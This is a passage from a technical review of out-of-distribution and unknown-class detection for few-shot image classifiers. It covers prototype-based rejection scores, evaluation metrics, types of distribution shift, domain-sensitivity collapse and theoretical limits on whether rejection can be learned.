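# Out-of-distribution detection for few-shot classifiers under large distribution shift

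## Few-shot classification and inputs that belong to no known class

Few-shot classification is a machine learning task in which a model sorts inputs into classes after seeing only a few labelled examples of each class, usually between one and sixteen. Most research on it uses images. The usual set-up assumes that every input belongs to one of these classes, so a classifier given a few pictures of two dog breeds will label a picture of a third breed, or of a tractor, as one of the two.

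Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, argue that the assumption is especially unrealistic in science and medicine, where it would cost too much to have an expert list every class in a dataset. A classifier used there needs some way to identify inputs that belong to none of its known classes. Methods for doing this are broadly called out-of-distribution detection, whether the classifier is few-shot or an ordinary one with thousands of examples per class. They work tolerably in many laboratory tests but are much less dependable when the data differ strongly from the model's training data, a description that covers several different situations.

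### Support set, queries and prototypes

A few-shot task has a support set of labelled examples and a set of queries, which are the unlabelled inputs that the classifier has to classify. The "way" of a task is the number of classes, and the "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class, so a 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled examples.

Five images are far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so the task depends on an encoder already trained on a large collection of other data. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's features. *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which the classes used to train the encoder do not overlap with the classes of the task.

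The simplest thing to do with features is to average them. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built a method on that idea, and much of the later work on rejection starts from it. For each class, the method averages the feature vectors of the support examples. The average is the class's prototype. A query then goes to the class whose prototype lies nearest. If one wants probabilities as well as an answer, a function called the softmax turns the distances d₁, d₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

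p(class k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

Snell and colleagues trained the encoder on many simulated few-shot tasks. For each task, they picked some training classes at random, split each class's examples into a small support set and some queries, computed the probabilities above, and adjusted the encoder to raise the probability of each query's true class. After this training, handling a new set of classes requires computing only a few averages, with no further training.

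### Rejecting by score and threshold

The formula cannot represent an unknown, meaning a query that belongs to no class in the support set, because the probabilities add up to one over the known classes for every input. The common fix is to compute a rejection score, a single number for how unfamiliar a query looks, and to reject the query when the score exceeds a threshold. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means familiar, and reject queries that score below the threshold.) Choosing the threshold from a handful of labels is difficult even when the score ranks queries correctly.

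Two very simple scores are the largest softmax probability and the distance from the query to the nearest prototype. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the first in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If no known class gets a high probability, the input is suspect. The score is useful for ranking inputs against each other, but they warned that it is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. Kvinge and colleagues call the second score MinDist and credit it to a 2019 paper by Kuan-Chieh Wang and others.

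In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that the state-of-the-art detectors of the time did not beat simple baselines when each known class had few examples, and they proposed a method of their own. Even for classifiers with plenty of data, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still describe the largest softmax probability as highly competitive on benchmarks, although they criticize it.

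### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, so its features are points in a plane. Class A has its prototype at (0,0) and class B at (4,0). Of four queries, one belongs to A and the other three belong to neither class.

| Query | Distance to A | Distance to B | Largest softmax probability | Distance to nearest prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, at (1,0) | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 1 |
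| Unknown, at (−10,0) | 10 | 14 | 0.98 | 10 |
| Unknown, at (2,10) | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0.50 | 10.2 |
| Unknown, at (0.5,0) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the known query gets a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, while the unknown query, ten times as far from the nearest known class, gets 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. No threshold on softmax confidence can accept the known query and reject the unknown one, because the unknown one scores higher. Any distance threshold between 1 and 10 separates them correctly.

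With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two distances. To the left of A that difference is always 4, so a query at (−1000,0) gets the same 0.98 confidence as a query at A's prototype. The unknown at (2,10) gets a low confidence only because it happens to be equally far from both prototypes.

The example uses plain distances, as Kvinge and colleagues do. Snell and colleagues mostly used squared distances, and those make the effect stronger. Write x for the query's features and cₖ for the prototype of class k:

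−‖x − cₖ‖² = −‖x‖² + 2cₖ·x − ‖cₖ‖²

The first term on the right, the query's squared length, is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves an expression linear in x. In the example, the log-odds for A over B are 16 − 8x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate. They equal 8 for the known query and 96 for the unknown query at (−10, 0), which gives confidences of 0.9997 and about 1 − 10⁻⁴².

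With squared distances, as Snell and colleagues point out, prototype classification amounts to modelling each class as a round Gaussian cloud of points around its prototype. Under that model, the query at (−10,0) has an extremely low density in both clouds, which is the information a rejector needs. The softmax loses this information because it divides one cloud's density by the sum of the two, but the distance to the nearest prototype keeps it.

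Other kinds of classifiers have this problem too. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that neural networks with piecewise linear outputs, a very common kind, almost always give high confidence far from their training data. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared detection scores on ordinary image classifiers and found that scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector tended to do best, which fits the algebra above. But they also found that known inputs had longer feature vectors than unknown ones. So although the example above shows what the softmax leaves out, real encoders shouldn't be assumed to place unknown inputs far to the left as it does.

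Both scores fail on the last row of the table. The unknown at (0.5,0) lies closer to A's prototype than the genuine member of A does, and it scores as more familiar on both. No threshold can accept the member while rejecting the unknown, and a better formula applied to the same two numbers wouldn't help either.

### Measuring rejection

Nearly every experiment on the subject reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen query from outside the known classes as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen query from a known class. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scoring gives 50%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the queries, so it needs no threshold.

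FPR95 is the share of unknown queries that the classifier wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. With 20 known queries, for example, the threshold is set to reject only the most unfamiliar one, and FPR95 is the share of unknown queries that pass the same threshold.

AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the largest softmax probability on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using crops from another photo collection as the unknowns. AUROC was high, at 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so about one unknown in three was still accepted as known. Their own method, ODIN, cut FPR95 to 4.3%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, later compared nearly 40 methods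 and found none that consistently performed best across datasets.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that papers disagree about which inputs count as positives when they report the false positive rate (FPR). Liang and colleagues count known inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count unknowns as positive, so their FPR, taken literally, is the share of *known* queries that the classifier rejects when it detects 95% of the unknowns. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score changes sign along with the labels, so it is safer to compare across papers.

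Li and colleagues found a real case of the table's last row. They trained a classifier on three kinds of CIFAR-10 image (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. They scored each dog image by Mahalanobis distance, which is related to MinDist but accounts for how widely the known features spread in each direction. AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of known and unknown images together, which no real detector could do, and even that did not cleanly separate the harder sets of unknowns from the known images.

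### Out-of-support, out-of-distribution, open-set

Whether an input counts as unknown depends on what it is compared with, and the literature has several names for the comparison. Kvinge and colleagues use the example of a collection of dog pictures. The labelled examples, called the support set, contain only Newfoundlands and pugs, while the queries also include Labradors and Tibetan terriers. A Labrador is *out-of-support* because it comes from the same collection as the labelled examples but belongs to a class with no labels. A picture from outside the collection, such as a scan of a handwritten digit, is *out-of-distribution*.

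They distinguish the two for several reasons. The differences between breeds are slight and rather arbitrary, whereas the usual tests of out-of-distribution detection mix something like random noise or digits in among photographs. An ordinary detector also has many examples of normal inputs, while a few-shot classifier has only a handful. Finally, the known classes change from task to task, so the next task may have Labradors in its support set and pugs outside it.

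The distinction is less sharp than the terms suggest, because whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the reference distribution. Zhang and colleagues define "out-of-distribution" through the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and a Labrador has zero probability under a distribution that contains only Newfoundlands and pugs. The Labrador is therefore out-of-distribution relative to those two breeds, but not relative to all the dogs in the collection. Kvinge and colleagues use the whole collection as the reference, which is sensible for a scientist who has a large set of images and labels for only a small part of it.

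*Open-set recognition* means classifying the known queries correctly and detecting the unknown ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) conclude in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that for classification this is essentially the same problem as out-of-distribution detection. The two communities test differently, though. According to Wang and colleagues, out-of-distribution researchers take their unknowns from other datasets, while open-set researchers take them from other classes. Methods that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the other. Xue and colleagues define few-shot open-set recognition to cover any query from an unknown class, so it includes out-of-support detection, where the unknowns come from the same source as the knowns.

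### Three meanings of "large distribution shift"

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to. For a few-shot classifier, such a difference can arise in three places, and when a paper reports problems "under large shift", the phrase may refer to any of them.

**Training-to-task shift** is the difference between the data that trained the encoder and the data of the few-shot task. For example, an encoder trained on holiday photographs may have to serve a task on X-ray images. Researchers in cross-domain few-shot learning study this case. The shift varies in degree, and Setlur, Li and Smith argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that most few-shot benchmarks already contain some of it, because their training and test classes are disjoint. This shift makes rejection difficult because it affects every input in the task. The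 known queries are as unfamiliar to the encoder as the unknown ones, so unfamiliarity alone no longer identifies the unknowns. The encoder may also lack the features needed to distinguish the task's classes, as the classifier for cats, airplanes and trucks lacked the features for dogs.

**Support-to-query shift** is a change in how inputs look between the support set and the queries, while the classes stay the same. Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, with causes such as a deteriorating sensor or varying lighting. In one of their illustrations, the support images have grainy noise and the queries have altered contrast. They distinguish it from cross-domain few-shot learning, where the support set and queries still come from the same distribution.

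In the two-dimensional example, suppose a new camera shifts every query upwards by 6, while the prototypes, computed from the old camera's images, stay fixed. The known query at (1,0) moves to (1,6). It is now 6.1 from A and 6.7 from B, so the classifier still picks the right class. But a cut-off of 5, which accepted the query before the shift, now rejects it.

As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so a classifier should recognise it as one rather than reject it as unknown. Bennequin and colleagues found that established few-shot methods lost considerable accuracy under this kind of shift, but they did not measure rejection because their tasks contained no unknowns. The evidence on rejection comes from classifiers with ample data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detectors at the time relied heavily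 on changes of appearance, though they were meant to find new classes, and so easily mistook altered pictures of known classes for unknowns. More recent methods still have this problem. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested four that keep updating a classifier on incoming unlabelled images, some of them corrupted and some from unknown classes. These methods had trouble balancing accuracy on the known classes against rejection of the unknown ones, and they kept unknowns out of their updates only imperfectly.

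The remaining case is **far unknowns**, which can appear even when the encoder suits the task and the known queries look just like the support set. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers into one detector, gives the usual definitions, in which a near unknown differs from the known classes only in what it depicts, while a far unknown also differs in general appearance.

A large shift of this kind generally makes rejection easier. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, show this with a detector that uses no class labels. It uses one image-generating network, trained on a single dataset and then frozen, to reduce each image to two numbers that describe how the network responds as noise gradually covers the image. The score is a softened distance from those numbers to the ones for about 100 unlabelled images of the known kind. With CIFAR-10 photographs as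 the known kind, the AUROC was 95.1% for house numbers but 54.7% for photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The paper reports an average of 93.7% over 12 pairs of datasets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair, the only one where the unknowns resemble the knowns, accounts for about 60% of the total shortfall from a perfect score, and the other eleven pairs average about 97%.

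A classifier's confidence also offers the least protection against near unknowns. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) treats as a distinct and neglected failure the case where an unknown is so close to a known class that the classifier accepts it with high confidence. The general rule that unknowns are harder to detect the nearer they are to known classes needs some caution, because it is partly true by construction. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious way to sort unknowns by meaning, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them.

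These failures have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse. A detector that is highly sensitive to changes in appearance will catch far unknowns, but it will also reject known queries from the new camera. Making it insensitive to appearance reduces those false rejections but removes the easiest signal for detecting far unknowns. Neither change helps when the encoder maps two species to the same point.

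### The problem as Kvinge and colleagues stated it

In the limitations section of their 2021 paper, Kvinge and colleagues write that all existing methods for out-of-support detection perform poorly on data "significantly different from the model's test set". They call this "a major obstacle blocking the use of these models in many science domains".

The words "test set" are almost certainly a slip, because their experiment varied the difference from the *training* data. They trained encoders on ImageNet photographs and then set tasks on other collections, including handwritten characters, aircraft, textures and fruit. Rejection was generally worse on these than on held-out ImageNet classes. Elsewhere they describe the difficulty as one of datasets that differ from those the models were trained on, so the claim concerns the shift between training data and task. Within each task, the support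 set, known queries and unknowns all came from one collection, so the unknowns were near ones and nobody deliberately changed the appearance of the queries.

"All existing methods" also overstates the comparison, which covered only five methods, all based on prototypes and three of them the authors' own. They left comparison with other families of few-shot learners to future work. The obstacle they describe in science domains is a plausible judgement, but none of the datasets in the experiment contained scientific measurements.

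## Theory: why unfamiliar inputs become hard to separate

A few-shot rejector can fail because its support set is too small to show where the known classes lie, or because its encoder puts known and unknown inputs in nearly the same place. Extra labels help with the first problem but hardly at all with the second. A simple model of the features shows this and gives a rough estimate of the size of each effect.

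### The cost of a small support set

Suppose the encoder outputs d features, and every class forms a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in each direction. A prototype averaged from n support examples misses the true centre of its class by a random error, with variance 1/n in each direction. A known query scatters around the same centre with variance 1. The difference between the query x and the prototype c therefore has variance 1 + 1/n in each direction, and adding up all d directions gives the mean squared distance:

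Known query: E‖x − c‖² = d(1 + 1/n)

Unknown query: E‖x − c‖² = d(1 + 1/n) + Δ

Here Δ is the squared gap between the centre of the known class and the centre of the unknown query's own class.

The difference between the two lines is Δ, however many shots there are. More shots only make the squared distances vary less around their means. Their variance is 2d(1 + 1/n)² for known queries and 2d(1 + 1/n)² + 4Δ(1 + 1/n) for unknown ones. With hundreds of features both distributions are close to normal, so AUROC is approximately Φ(Δ/s), where s² is the sum of the two variances and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 512 features:

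| Shots | AUROC with Δ = 64 | AUROC with Δ = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 57% |
| 5 | 87% | 61% |
| 16 | 90% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 64% |

These figures are for a single known class and assume that the known and unknown queries are compared with separately sampled prototypes. If both are compared with the same prototype, part of its error cancels and the first figure rises from 75% to 78%.

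With the wider gap, going from one shot to five raises AUROC by 12 percentage points, and unlimited further labelling adds only four more. With the narrower gap, AUROC is only 64% even with a perfect prototype, because the queries themselves are still scattered. Halving the distance between two class centres without changing the scatter moves a task from the middle column to the right-hand one. If an encoder halves this distance on unfamiliar data, more labels for the known classes will not restore it.

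Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, found the same factor of 1 + 1/n in a lower bound on the accuracy of prototype classifiers. The bound applies to classifying queries among known classes, not rejecting unknown ones, but it levels off with more shots for the same reason. They also found that a network trained on ten-shot tasks was nine percentage points less accurate on one-shot tasks than a network trained on one-shot tasks. They argue that ten-shot training does less to make the encoder keep each class compact, and that the remaining spread lowers accuracy more when there is only one support example.

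*A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) identifies another source of error, the varying length of feature vectors. Scaling them all to the same length improves accuracy, even though it doesn't reduce the scatter within classes relative to the distance between classes. It is less clear that scaling helps a classifier reject unknown inputs, because it removes the difference in length that Wang and colleagues found between known and unknown inputs.

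The figures in the right-hand column are low even though Δ = 16 means that the two centres are four standard deviations apart. Ordinary distance combines the one direction that separates the centres with 511 others that contain only noise. A rejector that measured queries along the separating direction alone would have an AUROC of 99.8%. But that direction depends on the unknown class, and the support set contains no examples of that class.

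### Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and energy scores

Mahalanobis distance tries to weight directions sensibly using the known data alone. It divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of the known features there:

M(x) = (x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. A deviation then counts for more in a direction where known inputs hardly vary.

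A few-shot task does not have enough data to estimate Σ. With five classes and five support examples each, subtracting the class mean from each example leaves five remainders per class that sum to zero. Four of them determine the fifth, so the five classes supply at most 5 × 4 = 20 independent directions, and the estimated covariance has rank at most 20. With 512 features, the estimate has zero variance in at least 492 directions, where the formula would divide by zero. In a one-shot task, the estimate is zero everywhere.

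The estimated variance is also wrong in the other 20 directions. In the round-cloud model, the true variance is 1 in each of 512 directions. An unbiased estimate has the correct total of 512 on average, but all of that variance falls in 20 directions, at about 26 each.

One option is to use only those 20 directions, but this throws away most of the features. Another is shrinkage, which in its simplest form adds a constant λ to every variance, so that a deviation in an unseen direction has weight 1/λ. With 492 such directions, the choice of λ strongly affects the score. The support examples are little help in choosing it because they do not deviate from their own prototypes in those directions.

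Cao and colleagues considered a classical method that needs the same covariance matrix, but judged the estimates too unstable in few-shot tasks. They estimated the covariance from the encoder's training classes instead. This is reasonable if the new classes have a similar covariance, which is doubtful when the shift from training to task is large. Kvinge and colleagues' method needs no covariance matrix because it relies on a fixed point in feature space, which they call the generic representation.

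The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a query to its k-th closest labelled example. In a one-shot task with k = 1, it equals the distance to the nearest prototype. With more shots, it can fit irregularly shaped classes better, but it lacks the benefit of averaging. In the round-cloud model, the mean squared distance from a known query to any one labelled example of its class stays at the one-shot value, 2d, however many examples there are.

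The energy score works on a classifier's logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax. With fₖ for the logit of class k, it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

and a higher energy means a less familiar input. If the logits are negative distances to prototypes, energy is a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest one. In the two-dimensional example given earlier, the known query at (1,0) has an energy of 0.87 and the unknown at (−10,0) has 9.98, so energy correctly orders a pair that softmax confidence had the wrong way round. Ordinary classifiers get their logits from a final linear layer, though, and those need not behave like distances.

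### Domain-sensitivity collapse

The model above takes the gap Δ as given. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) suggest why a network might fail to separate even inputs that look nothing like the known classes. They study classifiers trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides from one type of microscope. All the training images share the domain's general look, so features that describe it do not help tell the classes apart, and training does not favor keeping them. The network may then stop responding to the differences between a tissue slide and a satellite photograph. The researchers call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

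A simple illustration is a linear model with two classes. An input is x = y·a + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is a fixed direction, and s is everything unrelated to the class. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalizes large entries in A. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without helping to predict y, so training removes it. If an unknown input differs from a known one by a shift δ in one of those directions, Aδ is close to zero and the features barely change.

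For a deep network, the argument starts by splitting the covariance of the known features into two parts:

Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first part describes how the class averages spread around the overall average, and its rank is at most C − 1 for C classes. The second part describes the scatter within classes. If training shrinks this scatter towards zero, nearly all the variation lies in C − 1 dimensions, which form the class subspace.

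Yang and colleagues use the effective rank to measure how strongly a network compresses its features into a few directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ). Variance spread evenly over ten directions gives an effective rank of 10. They trained a network with 2,048 features on six classes of colon tissue. Its features had an effective rank of 5.2, and less than 1% of their variance was within classes.

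Their Theorem 1 concerns nearest-neighbour distance. It assumes that features have a mean squared length of at most τ² outside the class subspace, and that known and unknown inputs differ by at most ε inside it. Then

W₁(known scores, unknown scores) ≤ ε + 4τ²

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one would have to move the scores of one group to reproduce those of the other. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to the directions outside the subspace, but shrinkage caps the weight at 1/λ, so their contribution stays of order τ²/λ.

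Proposition 1 is the counterpart for energy and the largest softmax probability:

W₁(known scores, unknown scores) ≤ ‖W‖ε + Lητ

Here W is the matrix of the final layer, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and η is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector outside the class subspace. L is at most 1 for the energy score and 2 for the softmax score. If the final layer removes almost everything outside the subspace, η is close to zero, and these scores can lose signal that the features still contain.

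The theory depends heavily on ε. It explains why a network would discard directions outside the class subspace, but it assumes that unknown inputs land among the known ones inside it. The bounds also require unknown inputs to have little feature length outside the subspace. In 38 of 40 data splits, they had more than the known inputs did, which gives a distance score some signal for separating the two. The theorem also contains an error. It has a τ² term where the proof in the appendix supports only a term of order τ, which is ten times larger when τ = 0.1.

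These bounds also don't imply a low AUROC. If all known inputs scored between 0 and 0.01 and all unknowns between 0.02 and 0.03, W₁ would be only about 0.02, but AUROC would be 100%. Collapse also reduces the spread of the known scores, so a small difference may still be enough to rank inputs correctly. Yang and colleagues present the bounds as a diagnosis of why scores fail and don't claim they are tight. That reading seems right, and the case for the theory rests mostly on the experiments.

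### Tests on eight datasets, and a remedy

The eight datasets cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and household waste. Yang and colleagues held back about a third of the classes in each as near unknowns. The far unknowns came from other sources and included handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, was close to the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks, with an effective rank of 308 for five classes, and waste, with an effective rank of 79 for six classes.

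Their remedy, teacher-guided training, takes the missing features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder trained without labels on a huge, varied collection of images. For each training image, they compute the DINOv2 features and remove the directions that separate the class averages. The remainder describes style, texture and other variation within classes, and the network being trained must predict it from its own features while also learning to classify. After training, they discard DINOv2 and the part of the network that made the predictions, so the finished classifier needs no extra computation to run.

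Their FPR95 follows the reversed convention, the share of *known* images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of the unknowns. For ResNet-50, averaged over the eight datasets, the results were as follows:

| Score | Far unknowns, ordinary training | Far unknowns, teacher-guided | Near unknowns, ordinary training | Near unknowns, teacher-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
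| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Largest softmax probability | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |

The remedy improves every score, with gains of around ten percentage points on far unknowns. Near unknowns remain very difficult to detect, and the paper describes the problem as "largely unsolved". Even the best combination in the table has to reject 59% of the known images to catch 95% of the new classes. Classification accuracy rose or hardly changed on seven datasets and fell by four points on yoga poses.

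DINOv2 without further training has the opposite weakness. With Mahalanobis distance on its frozen features, catching 95% of the far unknowns meant rejecting only 1.09% of the known images. For near unknowns the figure was 81.21%, and on colon tissue it was 100%. The frozen features easily separate house numbers from tissue slides, but they do little to separate a new type of tissue from the known ones. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the known classes lowered the near figure to 68.3% but raised the far figure to 22.3%.

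The results for individual datasets fit the theory less well. With the fine-tuned DINOv2 and Mahalanobis distance, the far figure was 0.06% on colon tissue and 59.8% on rocks, even though collapse in the ResNet-50 had been severe on colon tissue and mildest on rocks. The far figure corresponds more closely to the number of training images per class. It was below 5% on all four datasets with more than 2,000 images per class, and between 29% and 60% on the four with fewer than 1,000. The larger datasets also have the most uniform images, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters, but the results are not encouraging for classifiers with five examples per class.

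All of these classifiers had full training sets, from about 1,200 images of rocks to 108,000 of kidney tissue. A few-shot classifier usually keeps its encoder frozen, in which case the support set cannot cause a collapse. The encoder may already have collapsed if its earlier training was narrow, and fine-tuning on the support set could also cause a collapse. The frozen DINOv2 is the closest match to few-shot practice, but Yang and colleagues still had all the training images for estimating class averages and covariances, whereas a five-way, five-shot task would have 25.

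### The "wrong questions" argument

Since DINOv2 learned from such varied images, a narrow training set cannot be the whole reason near unknowns are hard to detect. Li and colleagues, whose classifier for cats, airplanes and trucks could not reject dogs, attribute the problem to the scores themselves. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a softmax score measures how uncertain the classifier is between its known classes. Users want to know whether the input comes from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures this.

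A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar, because it can be high for known inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, which gives a classifier good reason to be uncertain even though the photographs are ordinary known inputs. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with photographs of new classes, uncertainty separated the two with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also found that networks trained on ImageNet were no more uncertain about striped textures than about known images, and every uncertainty score they tried performed close to chance. Across 14 networks, thresholds on such scores that accepted 95% of known inputs also accepted more than 60% of unknown inputs on average.

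The researchers separate two kinds of error in distance scores. Sometimes the features of known and unknown inputs overlap, as with the cats and dogs. In other cases the features differ in only a few directions, and the rest obscure the difference, as in the 512-dimensional model above. To measure the second effect, they computed Mahalanobis distance using only the number of principal directions that worked best on the actual unknowns. AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a real detector can't select them without knowing what the unknowns will be.

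Larger models reduce both errors, though slowly. Even the largest version of DINOv2 left an error of more than 5% on the hardest ImageNet comparison. This limit comes from the linear classifier that Li and colleagues trained on both groups. A more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot, so their description of the error as irreducible is too strong.

Modelling the density of the known data and rejecting improbable inputs doesn't necessarily avoid these problems, because a perfect density model can detect unknown inputs less well than a bad one. The paper shows this with a one-dimensional example. Known inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unknown inputs follow one around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the known data scores inputs by their distance from 0 and reaches an AUROC of about 86%. A very bad model, which puts the centre of the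 known data far to the left, in effect scores inputs by how far right they are and reaches 92%. The perfect model does worse because it scores known inputs in the left tail as likely unknowns, although unknown inputs hardly ever appear there.

The argument only partly applies to few-shot classifiers. The networks in these experiments mostly learned from the known classes alone, whereas a few-shot encoder has seen many others and may well have learned how dogs differ from cats. That advantage shrinks as the task moves away from the encoder's training data. Irrelevant directions are likely to be a worse problem with few shots, because the support set gives little information about how known inputs normally vary. Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining as helpful but not a full solution, and the gains from teacher-guided training are consistent with that.

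*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends the criticism to any score that reduces an input to a single number. It proves that if different inputs can share the same score, there are distributions that differ from the known data and from each other but produce exactly the same scores. A detector that uses only this score does no better than chance at telling them apart. For example, unknowns might lie at the usual distance from a prototype but all on one side of it. The proof shows only that such distributions exist, and they may be rare in practice.

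A more everyday problem in the same paper's experiments was that common scores detected both corrupted images and new classes with a high AUROC but gave little indication of which was which. A classifier facing support-to-query shift needs to tell them apart. The paper's alternative records several statistics as a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes noise from the input step by step. This method identified the type of shift, but it needs a generator trained on the known data, and five images per class are hardly enough to train one.

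### Whether rejection can be learned at all

These criticisms leave open whether some other method could come with a guarantee. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, gave the question a precise form. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with one distribution of known inputs and one of unknown inputs, and a family of decision rules. Rejection is learnable if a single algorithm A, trained on n known examples S and no unknown ones, satisfies

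E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

in every situation in the collection. R is the average loss on a mixture of known and unknown inputs, and the minimum (strictly, the infimum) is over all rules h in the family. The important part is that the same ε(n) has to work everywhere.

Rejection is not learnable across every possible situation, because known and unknown inputs can overlap. If their distributions are identical, accepting everything gives an error rate of α, the share of unknowns among the queries, and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. Accepting everything is better when α is below one half, but the training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can determine which rule to use.

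Fang and colleagues showed that rejection remains unlearnable even over all non-overlapping situations if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension and a rule may accept infinitely many inputs. A finite VC dimension means there is a limit on how many points the rules can label in every possible way, and in ordinary classification it normally makes learning possible. For standard fully connected networks, rejection is learnable over these situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a 28 by 28 pixel grey image has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, so the exception is of little practical use.

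Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so the difficulty extends beyond choosing a threshold to ranking the inputs. They also proved that, for a fixed, finite list of known distributions on a bounded space, rejection is learnable exactly when some rule in the family is nearly optimal on the known inputs and on all the possible unknowns at once. They conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

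Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability whenever some rule in the family makes no errors. Their counterexample is a simple family of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of known numbers does not reveal which number to exclude. They also showed that no method can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where known and unknown inputs do not overlap, where α is the fraction of queries that are unknown. If half the queries are unknown, this bound is 25%.

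The results are more positive for far unknowns. Suppose we know that every unknown lies more than a distance τ from every possible known input. Then a detector can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an unknown, and the balls cover more of the known inputs as examples accumulate. If the known inputs occupy a region of limited size, we can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Otherwise the method still works eventually, but no number fixed in advance is enough in every situation. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees for near unknowns if the density of either group cannot change too abruptly.

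A result that holds only with enough examples is of little use with five shots. In the 512-dimensional model, two members of the same class are typically about 32 apart, while the class centres in the easier case are 8 apart. Balls with a radius of 8 around five support examples would contain practically no queries from known classes, so the detector would reject nearly every query.

Impossibility theorems of this kind rule out a guarantee for all tasks, but detectors can still work well on many of them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real datasets are well behaved. The positive theorems apply only if the data has the assumed gap or smoothness, which examples of known classes alone cannot confirm. A batch of unlabelled queries might confirm it, since the batch could include inputs from unknown classes.

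## Experiments within one dataset: distance rules and trained rejectors

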